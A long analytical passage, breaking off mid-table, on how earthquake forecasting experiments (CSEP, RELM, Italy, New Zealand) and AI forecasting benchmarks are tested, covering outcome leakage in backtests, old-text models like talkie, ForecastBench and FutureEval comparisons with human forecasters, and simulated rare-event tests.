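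There is much less data on larger earthquakes. In the supplementary material to the same paper, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compare the models for magnitude 4.95 and above, using seven earthquakes from one period and six from another. The gains swung widely early in each period. Even these comparisons mostly cover moderate earthquakes, since only one earthquake in the whole 11 years had a magnitude of 7 or more.

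### The RELM models on later earthquakes

Because the RELM forecasts were fixed rates, researchers could keep testing them after 2010. Strader and colleagues did so for 2011 through 2015, when only 12 main shocks occurred in the region. Eleven of the RELM forecasts, including the Helmstetter model's, were too high.

They also tested UCERF2, a model that USGS used for California's hazard maps and that relies largely on faults and ground deformation. It passed every test in both five-year periods. In direct comparisons, the Helmstetter model was significantly better over 2006 through 2010 and over the full ten years, but its lead in 2011 through 2015 alone was not significant. UCERF2 also forecast too few earthquakes when they applied it to the 40 years before 2007, which had 179 main shocks. A five-year test with a dozen or so earthquakes was too short to reveal this.

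Another attempt to improve the Helmstetter model shows why the testing rules are worth following. Rhoades and other seismologists built 16 hybrids, each multiplying the Helmstetter rates by a factor that depended on one or more other models. They fitted these factors to the 31 earthquakes of 2006 through 2010, including aftershocks. Most hybrids then seemed better than the original on those same earthquakes, and five hybrids seemed significantly better. The best gained more than 0.5 per earthquake in southern California, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

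Bayona and colleagues tested the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of 2011 through 2020 and found that none was significantly better than the original. The decade was unusually quiet; the 1990s had 83 earthquakes. The southern California hybrids forecast 44 earthquakes per decade in regions that had 13 or 16. The improvement disappeared even though the hybrids' developers were experienced, used a standard correction for overfitting and submitted their models for testing.

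### Ten years in Italy and New Zealand

*Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta et al., 2024) found that the best models used more than 100 years of earthquake data and included information on faults. The rankings changed little over time, which suggests that ten years were enough to separate good models from poor ones in Italy. But no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

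In New Zealand, one earthquake sequence changed the models' rankings. *Highlights from the first ten years of the New Zealand earthquake forecast* (Rhoades, Christophersen and colleagues, 2018) covers 235 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2008 through 2017. At least 54 belonged to the Canterbury sequence, which began in 2010 in an area that had been quiet and was not close to any fault known to slip quickly. Every five-year model forecast far too few earthquakes. In the first five years, the national hazard model, which includes faults, scored 0.7 per earthquake lower than a model that spread earthquakes evenly over the whole region. In the next five years, it scored 0.05 per earthquake higher.

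This comparison was somewhat unfair to the hazard model, which was designed to forecast only main shocks. On the 49 main shocks, it beat the even spread by about 0.35, though a model based on past earthquakes beat both. Rhoades and colleagues warn that a result from one period may not hold in another, even when it is based on many earthquakes. The Canterbury earthquakes are another case where dozens of outcomes had largely the same cause.

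The aftershock models produced much larger gains. In the six months after the magnitude 7.1 Darfield earthquake, which began the Canterbury sequence, ETAS gained almost 7 per earthquake over a model with fixed rates, a probability gain approaching 1,000. Over a version of that model that simply added each day's new earthquakes, ETAS gained about 4.5, or a factor of 90. Updating the reference model therefore cut the probability gain by more than nine tenths, but the remaining gain is still very large, and simple updating doesn't account for it.

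Aftershock models can also make large errors. In the three months after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016, the ETAS model forecast about 20% too many earthquakes and the STEP model about three times too many.

### Lost forecasts and a retired model

A ten-year test needs software that will keep running for that long. STEP performed best of the daily California models in the first period, but it was written in MATLAB, a commercial programming system, and the center shut it down in early 2013 because of a licensing problem. A Java replacement had been running since 2010, but it covered a smaller region, so the two records can't simply be combined.

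Processing failures permanently destroyed other forecasts, especially from 2016 on, according to Bayona and colleagues. When Serafini and colleagues prepared the archive for publication, they found that most models had missing days. Four models had two different forecasts for the same day, on five days in all. The researchers kept whichever forecast fitted better with those for the surrounding days, or the newer one if neither clearly fitted better. These duplicates hardly matter among 51,625 forecasts, but the researchers had to decide which forecast counted after the earthquakes had happened.

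For years, one model's forecasts implied about 4,600 times as many earthquakes as its published description did. Bayona and colleagues recommend reviewing its code. The center had checked that submitted programs gave the output their authors expected, but this kind of check can't detect the authors' own mistakes.

New Zealand's national network changed its processing system in 2012, and the testing center loaded the new catalog correctly only from September 2014 to August 2016. The center therefore produced no real-time forecasts for the country's largest sequence of the decade, which began with the Kaikōura earthquake in November 2016. An installation problem had already left the center without STEP results for the Canterbury earthquakes.

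Rhoades and colleagues later reran the models for Kaikōura with the best catalog available. The rerun was fair in one respect, because the center already had the code and the modelers could not change it. But it used the finished catalog, which can differ greatly from the real-time one. In the 24 hours after the Darfield earthquake, the real-time catalog recorded six aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more. About 18 months later, after analysts had worked through the backlog, the catalog listed 20 for the same period.

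### Do the tests measure what people need to know?

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer support CSEP, and Schorlemmer helped design its tests. But they write that it "has not yet come close" to the decisive progress in forecasting large earthquakes that many first expected, and they consider the steps so far very small.

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer's main complaint is that the tests reward models for forecasting aftershocks, while planners and engineers mostly want to know about the largest earthquakes. Consistent with this, the gains in California were greatest when there were many aftershocks to forecast. They also ask what ETAS adds in practice to the older aftershock formula, which already gave the chance that a larger earthquake would follow, and whether ETAS's finer detail changes any decision or lets officials call an area safe sooner.

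The second complaint concerns hazard maps. UCERF3, the successor to UCERF2, uses the Helmstetter model as one option for earthquakes away from the known faults, which is a success for RELM. But most of the hazard comes from large earthquakes on those faults, and Schoenberg and Schorlemmer know of no case in which CSEP has influenced that part of a hazard model.

The obstacle is partly technical. CSEP treats an earthquake as a point, although a large one can break hundreds of kilometers of fault. A hazard model gives the probability that particular stretches of fault will rupture, so a tester has to decide which stretches broke. This is often unclear, and fault maps are incomplete. Nobody has found a procedure that works without a person judging each case, and relying on such judgments would again leave room to interpret results afterwards. Modelers could instead spread the probability of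 a rupture starting along the length of each fault, but they would then be changing the model to suit the test.

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer also argue that pass/fail tests are a poor way to choose between models, because a vague model can pass more easily than a precise one that fits better. The two versions of the number test in California show this problem. They would compare models using log scores and drop several of the other tests.

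Even so, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer defend CSEP for keeping overfitting to a minimum, and call it a kind of gold standard that other fields lack. They write that many wildfire models are so poorly specified that they would give a probability of zero to what happened. Epidemiologists often forecast diseases with models at least 50 years old and pay little attention to how well the models fit. The closest comparison is with medicine before randomized trials, when doctors published many reports in favor of an operation, the portacaval shunt, that controlled trials later showed didn't work. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer concede that medical trials usually have more statistical power and clearer criteria for success.

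I find the defense convincing as an argument for the method, and the RELM hybrids are good evidence for it. But it doesn't answer the complaint about large earthquakes, because a test can be free of hindsight and still include almost none of the events that matter. Whether the existing results apply to large earthquakes depends on whether they follow the same rules as moderate ones. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer say there is already plenty of data if they do. If they don't, useful forecasts of large earthquakes might be centuries away.

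They also expect many earthquake forecasts from AI and from averages of many models, and think CSEP's rules may be the only protection against false claims of success. They especially criticize averages, which they say hide bad models "like rotten fruit in a milkshake." The California results don't fully support this criticism. Two averages of ETAS with a more flexible model had the highest gains from 2013 to 2016, although two others, which weighted models by their individual records, did no better than their best component.

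### What CSEP is doing now

CSEP is moving away from single centers that have to keep everything running. Its newer program, floatCSEP, packages the rules, data and models of an experiment so that other people can run it all on their own machines. This should make it easier to recover from a failure at one center, though someone still has to keep the packages working. The *2025 CSEP Workshop Report* (Werner, Serafini and Maechling, 2026) says that a journal reviewed the program and its documentation and published a paper about it in February 2026.

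The group also wants to test simulations of how stress builds up and breaks faults, including along the whole San Andreas system. Researchers have developed ways to compare two models' forecasts of entire ruptures, a step toward testing the fault-based models that CSEP has not yet tested. Comparing such forecasts with real ruptures is harder, for the reasons above. Werner and his colleagues had planned a global workshop on these questions, but as of February they hadn't been able to hold it, partly because of travel restrictions and because participants' time zones spanned 21 hours. About 15 people attended a smaller planning meeting.

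Anyone can now download the California forecasts and compare a new model with them, but the test can only be pseudo-prospective. Serafini and colleagues warn users about leakage and tell them to train only on earthquakes from before 2008. A careful researcher can follow that rule when the data is a few thousand lines of earthquake records.

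## Can a language model be tested on events it may already know about?

A language model learns from trillions of words, many of them undated or misdated, so keeping later events out of its training data is much harder than cutting off an earthquake catalog at 2008. Researchers still test language models on questions that have already resolved, a practice usually called *backtesting*, because they can score a year of past questions in an afternoon instead of waiting a year for new ones to resolve. Like a pseudo-prospective test in seismology, a backtest is meant to limit the model to what people knew on a chosen past date.

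*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how outcomes leak into tests on past events through training data, search tools and the choice of questions.

### Three kinds of leak

A model's official *knowledge cutoff* is the date when its training data is supposed to end. Developers publish it to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The GPT-4o model of August 2024 had an official cutoff of October 2023, and it answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 in San Francisco. This may have been a guess, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because the press was already discussing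 a November visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because a finished model can't have been trained on later events.

Search tools can return pages from after the cutoff date a researcher sets. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result had a January date but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

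The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher building a test in 2025 could include the question because she died in 2022. A "yes" could not have been recorded until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a forecaster given the test's date can infer that the answer is "no" without any information about her health.

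Long-range questions are especially likely to give away their answers by resolving early. Paleka and colleagues found "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024. The answer had to be "yes", because "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset resolved early. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test. This fixes the problem but excludes any question whose deadline has not passed.

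Questions that researchers generate from news articles leak their answers in another way, because news mostly reports things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would ask unless one had been found there. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 model on such questions without giving it any documents, and it reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four possible answers, where random guessing gives 25%.

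### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date only partly solves the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and more than 470 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models forecast much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap.

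The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's stated training cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). On questions from after both models' cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from training data that included the outcomes.

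An evaluator can't rule out leakage by reading a model's explanation. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written explanations didn't mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap (0.097) than the others (0.067).

### Limiting what a model can read

Many researchers have relied on the date filters of ordinary search engines. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, fetching roughly 100 pages for each of about 390 resolved questions. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. An AI model graded the pages and matched human annotators' grades on 76% of a sample.

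Some leaks are hard to spot. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, it returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

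El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. For each question, at least one available page revealed the answer. When the model saw only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Its score improved to 0.108 when the pages contained strong or direct leaks. Nearly all of its apparent skill on these 93 questions came from leaks, though the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

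The problem gets worse with longer horizons, because web pages have had more time to change. About 27% of Google's results for 2025 questions contained later information, compared with over 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022.

Researchers can have a second AI model screen each page for leaks before the forecaster sees it. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) did this without showing the screener the question or the answer, and an audit found leaks in only 1.37% of the remaining search results. But a forecaster could see up to 20 results per question. If leaks were spread at random, about a quarter of forecasts that used all 20 would include at least one leak, though not every leak gives away the answer.

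A frozen document collection is safer because everything in it was public by a known date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses about 20 million news pages that a web crawler saved before July 1, 2026. It pairs them with a simple keyword search that relies only on statistics from those pages, because a modern search engine can use later information to rank old documents. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with Covid-19.

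A frozen collection contains only what somebody saved. When Wang and colleagues added screened web search, models gained much more on questions about technology, health and culture, probably because the news archive lacked the relevant company and regulator pages. A low score in such a test may therefore reflect missing evidence more than poor judgment.

### Replaying prediction markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models by replaying 216 yes/no markets from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each model can read only Reddit posts and comments from before a chosen date, drawn from a collection of about 18 million. The paper compares the model's forecast with the outcome and with the market price on that date, which summarizes what traders believed. All nine models were older than the test period, so they were unlikely to know the outcomes.

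Reading Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The largest percentage improvement was 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. But it made forecasts worse where the posts were mostly hype. Many of the entertainment markets were about whether a certain song would be number one that week, and nearly all of them resolved "no". Models usually predicted "no" without Reddit, but often predicted "yes" after reading fans' posts.

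Hindcast has a weakness in how it selects questions. Ye and colleagues kept only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. Wang and colleagues object that this favors questions whose answers are already in the archive. The filter also removes surprising outcomes, which matter most in a test of rare events.

Ye and colleagues also balanced the outcomes. In the original pool, 83% of resolved markets ended in "no", but the test has 106 that ended in "yes" and 110 in "no". A forecaster who gave every market a 17% chance of "yes" would be calibrated on the pool but badly miscalibrated on the test. Balancing prevents a model from scoring well by always predicting "no", but it makes the test unsuitable for checking calibration on real markets.

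The horizons are short, too. The median time between the forecast date and the market's close was 23 days.

### Writing new questions after the cutoff

The most direct way to ensure that a model hasn't memorized outcomes is to test it on events that happened after its training. Wang and colleagues generated 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, a date after the stated or estimated cutoffs of the eight models they tested with search. Without search, the best model had a Brier score of about 0.20, so it hadn't memorized most of the answers. The frozen archive alone provided about four fifths of the improvement that models got from the archive and web search together, which suggests that web pages that leaked the answers explain little of the improvement.

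Seven of the eight models were released after July 1, so the test doesn't meet the stricter release-date standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, also had the latest stated cutoff, June 2026. It may be a better forecaster or have more recent background knowledge, but a few leaked outcomes could have helped.

The questions may also repeat the Queen Elizabeth problem. Their deadlines run up to 184 days after July 1, but all the questions had been settled by September 17 (day 78). Wang and colleagues give the example of whether GPT-6 will be released by September 30, 2026. A question like that could normally be settled by mid-September only if the answer was "yes". This favors models that lean toward "yes", though it doesn't help a model that knows nothing about how the set was built.

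### When a good score doesn't carry over

Even a test without leaks may not predict how well a model will forecast in real use. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can copy human forecasts it finds in its training data or through search. Matching those forecasts then shows little independent skill, and the model may do worse on questions nobody has forecast. Test questions also reflect the interests of users on the platforms they come from. Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency prices, and Manifold has personal ones, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today.

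Leaderboards can also reward overconfidence when one event influences many answers. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that determines whether a second coin will land heads two thirds or one third of the time. Before anyone sees the second coin land, the honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which earns an average log score of −0.69. A forecaster who always says 67% earns −0.64 if the hidden toss favors heads and −0.87 if it favors tails. This forecaster scores worse on average than one who says 50%, but over many flips has about a 50% chance of finishing ahead.

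If many models gamble this way in different directions, the top-ranked model will probably be one that gambled and got lucky. Like the hidden toss, an election can affect the answers to hundreds of questions about the following year. Testing models from several starting dates makes a model less likely to keep getting lucky, because different events will matter each time.

If a model does well on questions from after its release, with documents frozen before the forecast date, that is reasonable evidence that it can forecast similar questions weeks or months ahead. Doing well on events from before its training cutoff is hardly evidence of this. A bad result on those events is more informative, because leaked information usually raises a model's score.

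None of these tests can evaluate forecasts decades ahead, because the forecast horizon can't be longer than the time since the model's training ended. In December 2026, the limit for a model with a June 2026 cutoff is about six months. Paleka and colleagues expect this limit to keep shrinking as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs.

### A model that stopped reading in 1930

Using models trained only on old text is the one way to test decades-long forecasts today. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 can forecast events in 1960, and we can check its forecasts against what happened. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about a Polish model of this kind, lists several others, including Ranke-4B, which has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has one for each year from 1999 to 2024.

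In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie, which they believed was the largest such model, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

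Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. The measure is *bits per byte*:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

An increase in surprise of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable. Levine and colleagues averaged the results by decade and found that surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most noticeably for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

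In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise around the cutoffs of several models, including their own TypewriterLM. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no rise, which supports the view that the models with earlier cutoffs contain less information about later events.

But the probability a model assigns to a description of an event depends partly on vocabulary, so it is not a forecast of the event. A model trained only on text from before 1930 would assign a low probability to the name "Vietnam" even if it assigned a fairly high probability to a war in French Indochina. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that modern models can do worse than chance when picking out authentic period text by its probability, because they assign higher probabilities to modern wording.

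These tests also include only events that happened, but measuring calibration requires some that might have happened and didn't. So the leveling off after the 1960s doesn't show that talkie could forecast the 2000s as well as the 1970s.

### Leaks from the future into old text

A training set of old text can contain later information too. A smaller version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version had learned some details of World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a library catalog that can list a journal under the year it first appeared, which let later volumes pass the date filter.

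They also asked the models directly about events. The conversational version of talkie gave correct details for only 0.9% of 1,025 events from after its cutoff. But it did so for only 53% of earlier events, so it may have read about some later events and been unable to recall them. Even a few leaks could matter a lot in a forecasting test, since knowing that the war happened and who won would help with thousands of questions about the following decades.

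Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and to write conversations with it when training it as a conversational assistant. This training added modern influence, so a forecasting test should use the version from before it.

Talkie is also a weak model by current standards. When *Chronologic* asked models to write out answers to knowledge questions about the past, Talkie's conversational version scored 23, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Poor scanning is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues estimate that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones, and that simple cleaning raises this to 70%. They think they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

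### What a forecast from 1930 could show

The 2026 studies of talkie and TypewriterLM measure surprise, recall and style but don't score explicit probability forecasts. Luo and colleagues mention retrospective forecasting only as future work. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* complains that talkie's announcement makes claims about prediction without giving other researchers what they need to reproduce the experiment.

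A proper test would ask talkie for the probability of "yes" on thousands of questions, many of which resolved "no". Someone who knows the twentieth century shouldn't choose the questions freely, because asking whether Germany will be divided suggests that it might be. It would be safer to generate them by a fixed rule, such as asking whether each country in a 1930 almanac will have more people in 1960, or to take them from predictions published at the time.

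If talkie's answers were calibrated, they would be direct evidence that a language model can learn to forecast 30 years ahead from text alone, which is more than any backtest of an ordinary model can offer. But the evidence would come from a single period in which the Depression and World War II influenced nearly everything, so thousands of questions might count as only a few independent ones. Models with different cutoffs would help somewhat, though the war would affect the outcomes of forecasts from both 1913 and 1930.

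The result would also apply only to talkie, not to the much larger models that people now ask about 2050. Researchers could partly address this by training old-text models of several sizes and checking whether long-range calibration improves with size, which Levine and colleagues hope to do. If talkie failed, that would be weak evidence against today's models, since its small size and the badly scanned books it learned from might explain the failure.

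## How well do AI systems forecast now, and how do they handle rare events?

The surest way to keep outcomes from leaking into a test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. ForecastBench, a leading live test of AI forecasters, does this in regular rounds. It takes *market questions* from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and generates *dataset questions* from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Scores run from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% earns a 50, according to the research group Epoch AI. The score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score after an adjustment for question difficulty.

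In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, uses language models to split a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and make several forecasts, which another model combines into one. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

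"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good", because the data are consistent with both equal accuracy and a modest human lead. The p-value for the test of equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If Google DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about one time in seven.

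### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters did not answer any of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that it relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

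The extrapolation for market questions uses each forecaster's advantage over the market. The institute calculates this by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question, based on the price on the day forecasts were due, from the forecaster's score. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their resolved market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market. An AI system that beat the 2026 market by the same margin would tie with them. This comparison is fair if markets were about as hard to beat in both years.

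The small number of questions seems a bigger problem than their age. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The 95% confidence interval for their lead over the market ran from 0.002 to 0.035, so the true lead might have been close to zero or twice the estimate.

The published scores can also change when the forecasts haven't. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' market score as 80.3, against 75.8 for the best AI system. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6. Dominus traced the drop to the scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions. Newer questions had been harder, so all scores fell, and only scores from the same day are comparable.

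### What the supplied price is worth

Everyone who answers a market question on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, can see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. An AI system could do well just by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted every supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on August 11, 2026. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better. The institute also runs its own plain models with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The price therefore accounted for nearly all of their apparent skill, and copying it would have scored higher.

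Cassi's system scored 76.6, while even a forecaster who copied the newer price on the due date would have scored only 72.3. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the due-date price. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. But Cassi's system and the superforecasters had attracted attention before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to consider them separately. Each then beats the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Copying therefore explains most of the leaderboard, but probably not the top scores.

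The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 that could settle much of this, but it doesn't seem to have published any results by early December.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus's FutureEval test partly avoids both objections. Each season, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on Metaculus, answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question, and the bots had the last 90 minutes of those three days. Metaculus used 198 other questions to pick a team of the ten best bots, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on 99 questions. Picking the bots on separate questions kept lucky results in the selection from inflating their team's score in the comparison.

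For yes/no questions, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the latest results, published on December 1 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The latest score is a difference of about 0.3% in probability, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

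Bots also held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes a forecasting bot. The best AI systems now seem to be about as good as the best people at questions of this kind.

The questions have short horizons, though. FutureEval's spring questions opened between January 7 and April 15 and resolved by the end of May, so each ran for less than five months. The Cassi entry that Dominus tested is dated May 10, so its August score could include only questions that resolved within about three months. The superforecasters' answers had been open for just over two years. These scores don't measure whether skill over a few months carries over to decades.

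Live tests also provide little evidence of how well AI systems forecast rare events. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the benchmark includes enough unlikely events. But forecasters can get most of the answer from the price, and the Brier score hardly penalizes errors in small probabilities.

A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI solved one in September. But events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, so picking out this forecast because it failed is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. Alexander's broader claim, that top forecasters have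 underestimated AI progress every year, is more worrying, although those failures probably share a cause and shouldn't be counted separately.

### Replaying a city 1,000 times

A simulation can supply thousands of outcomes for a forecasting question, while the real world supplies only one. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used this to measure how language models handle rare events. They paused a simulation partway through and wrote a report on its history and current state. A model read the report and gave probabilities for what would happen next. The researchers then restarted the simulation from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster struck in 15 of the replays, they took its true probability to be 1.5%.

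A forecast's expected penalty can be calculated directly from an estimate of the true probability, without waiting for an outcome that may be lucky or unlucky. For rare events, the measure used was excess log loss. The estimated probability also has some error, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for 1,000 replays when the true probability is 1.5%.

One of the simulators Lee and colleagues used was Micropolis, the open-source version of the 1989 game SimCity, which they ran with no player. They paused 15 cities at two points each and asked 25 questions for each of four periods, the next three, five, seven and ten game years, making 3,000 questions in all. Replaying ten game years takes about a tenth of a second. The 940 questions with a true probability above zero and up to 5% had an average true probability of 1.5%. If they had run each city forward only once, they would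 have seen about 14 of these events, many of them in the same few cities.

All 24 models given the questions overestimated how likely the rare events were. The same happened in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete.

| Simulator | Rare-event questions | Average true probability | Range of models' average forecasts | Models that beat the base rate |
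|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | 940 | 0.015 | 0.05–0.30 | 16 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | 300 | 0.02 | 0.13–0.34 | 9 of 24 |

The base rate here is the average probability for similar questions in the other simulated cities or games. Every model did worse on the rare events than a forecaster who always said 5%, though that forecaster has the unfair advantage of knowing that no probability is above 5%. In Micropolis, more capable models overestimated less. The correlation between a model's average forecast and its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, was −0.68.

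### How a calibrated forecaster can look too high

These figures don't quite show that language models exaggerate small risks, because Lee and colleagues chose the questions by their true probabilities, which the models couldn't see. The replays start from the full saved game, while the models read only a report on it.

Suppose many cities have identical reports, but the chance of a plane crash is 1% in half of them and 19% in the other half because of something the report leaves out. The best possible forecast from the report is 10% for every city, and a forecaster who gives it is perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who keeps only the questions with true probabilities up to 5% will conclude that this forecaster exaggerates the risk tenfold. If the evaluator keeps only the 19% cities instead, the same forecaster will seem to underestimate the risk by almost half.

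Lee and colleagues chose the questions before drawing any outcomes, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma in its usual form. But selecting questions by a hidden probability has a milder version of the same effect. They acknowledge that some of the models' excess loss may come from missing information.

A rough calculation shows how much of the overestimation missing information could explain. If a forecaster is calibrated over all 3,000 questions, its overestimates on some must offset its underestimates on others. The true probability was above 5% on 1,234 of the questions. A calibrated model that averaged 5% on the rare events would have to underestimate those 1,234 by about three percentage points on average, which could easily result from missing information. One that averaged 30% would have to underestimate them by at least 22 points. The models' errors on questions of middling probability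 ran in both directions, so missing information is unlikely to account for the largest overestimates.

The comparison between models is more trustworthy, since they all read the same reports. A model could still do well on the rare events by giving low probabilities to everything. In FreeCiv, the nine models that beat the base rate on rare events were the ones with the lowest forecasts overall, which made them less accurate on likelier events. Low forecasts don't seem to explain the Micropolis results, because the more capable models also scored better across all 3,000 questions, where giving low probabilities to everything would worsen their scores. The Micropolis results are therefore good evidence that stronger models judge small probabilities better than weaker ones, but much poorer evidence of how well calibrated any of them is.

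The instructions may also have made the models look worse. They mentioned the Brier score, which gives forecasters little reason to be precise about small risks, but Lee and colleagues scored the rare events by log loss. Most models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Lee and colleagues report that the size of the bias depends on how they asked the models for forecasts.

Sorting the questions by forecast, the remedy for the forecaster's dilemma, would also avoid the selection problem, however much the report left out.

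### When stronger models did worse

In May 2026, three of the same researchers had reported a failure that gets worse as models improve (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026, *Is Capability a Liability?*). They asked models to forecast quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then suddenly stop growing, such as cases in an epidemic. Each model gave five percentiles instead of a single probability. The 90th percentile, for example, is the number that the outcome has only a 10% chance of exceeding, by the model's estimate.

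Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), weighting every threshold equally. They compared the scores with the models' positions on the Epoch index. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models forecast better.

| Forecasts of | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
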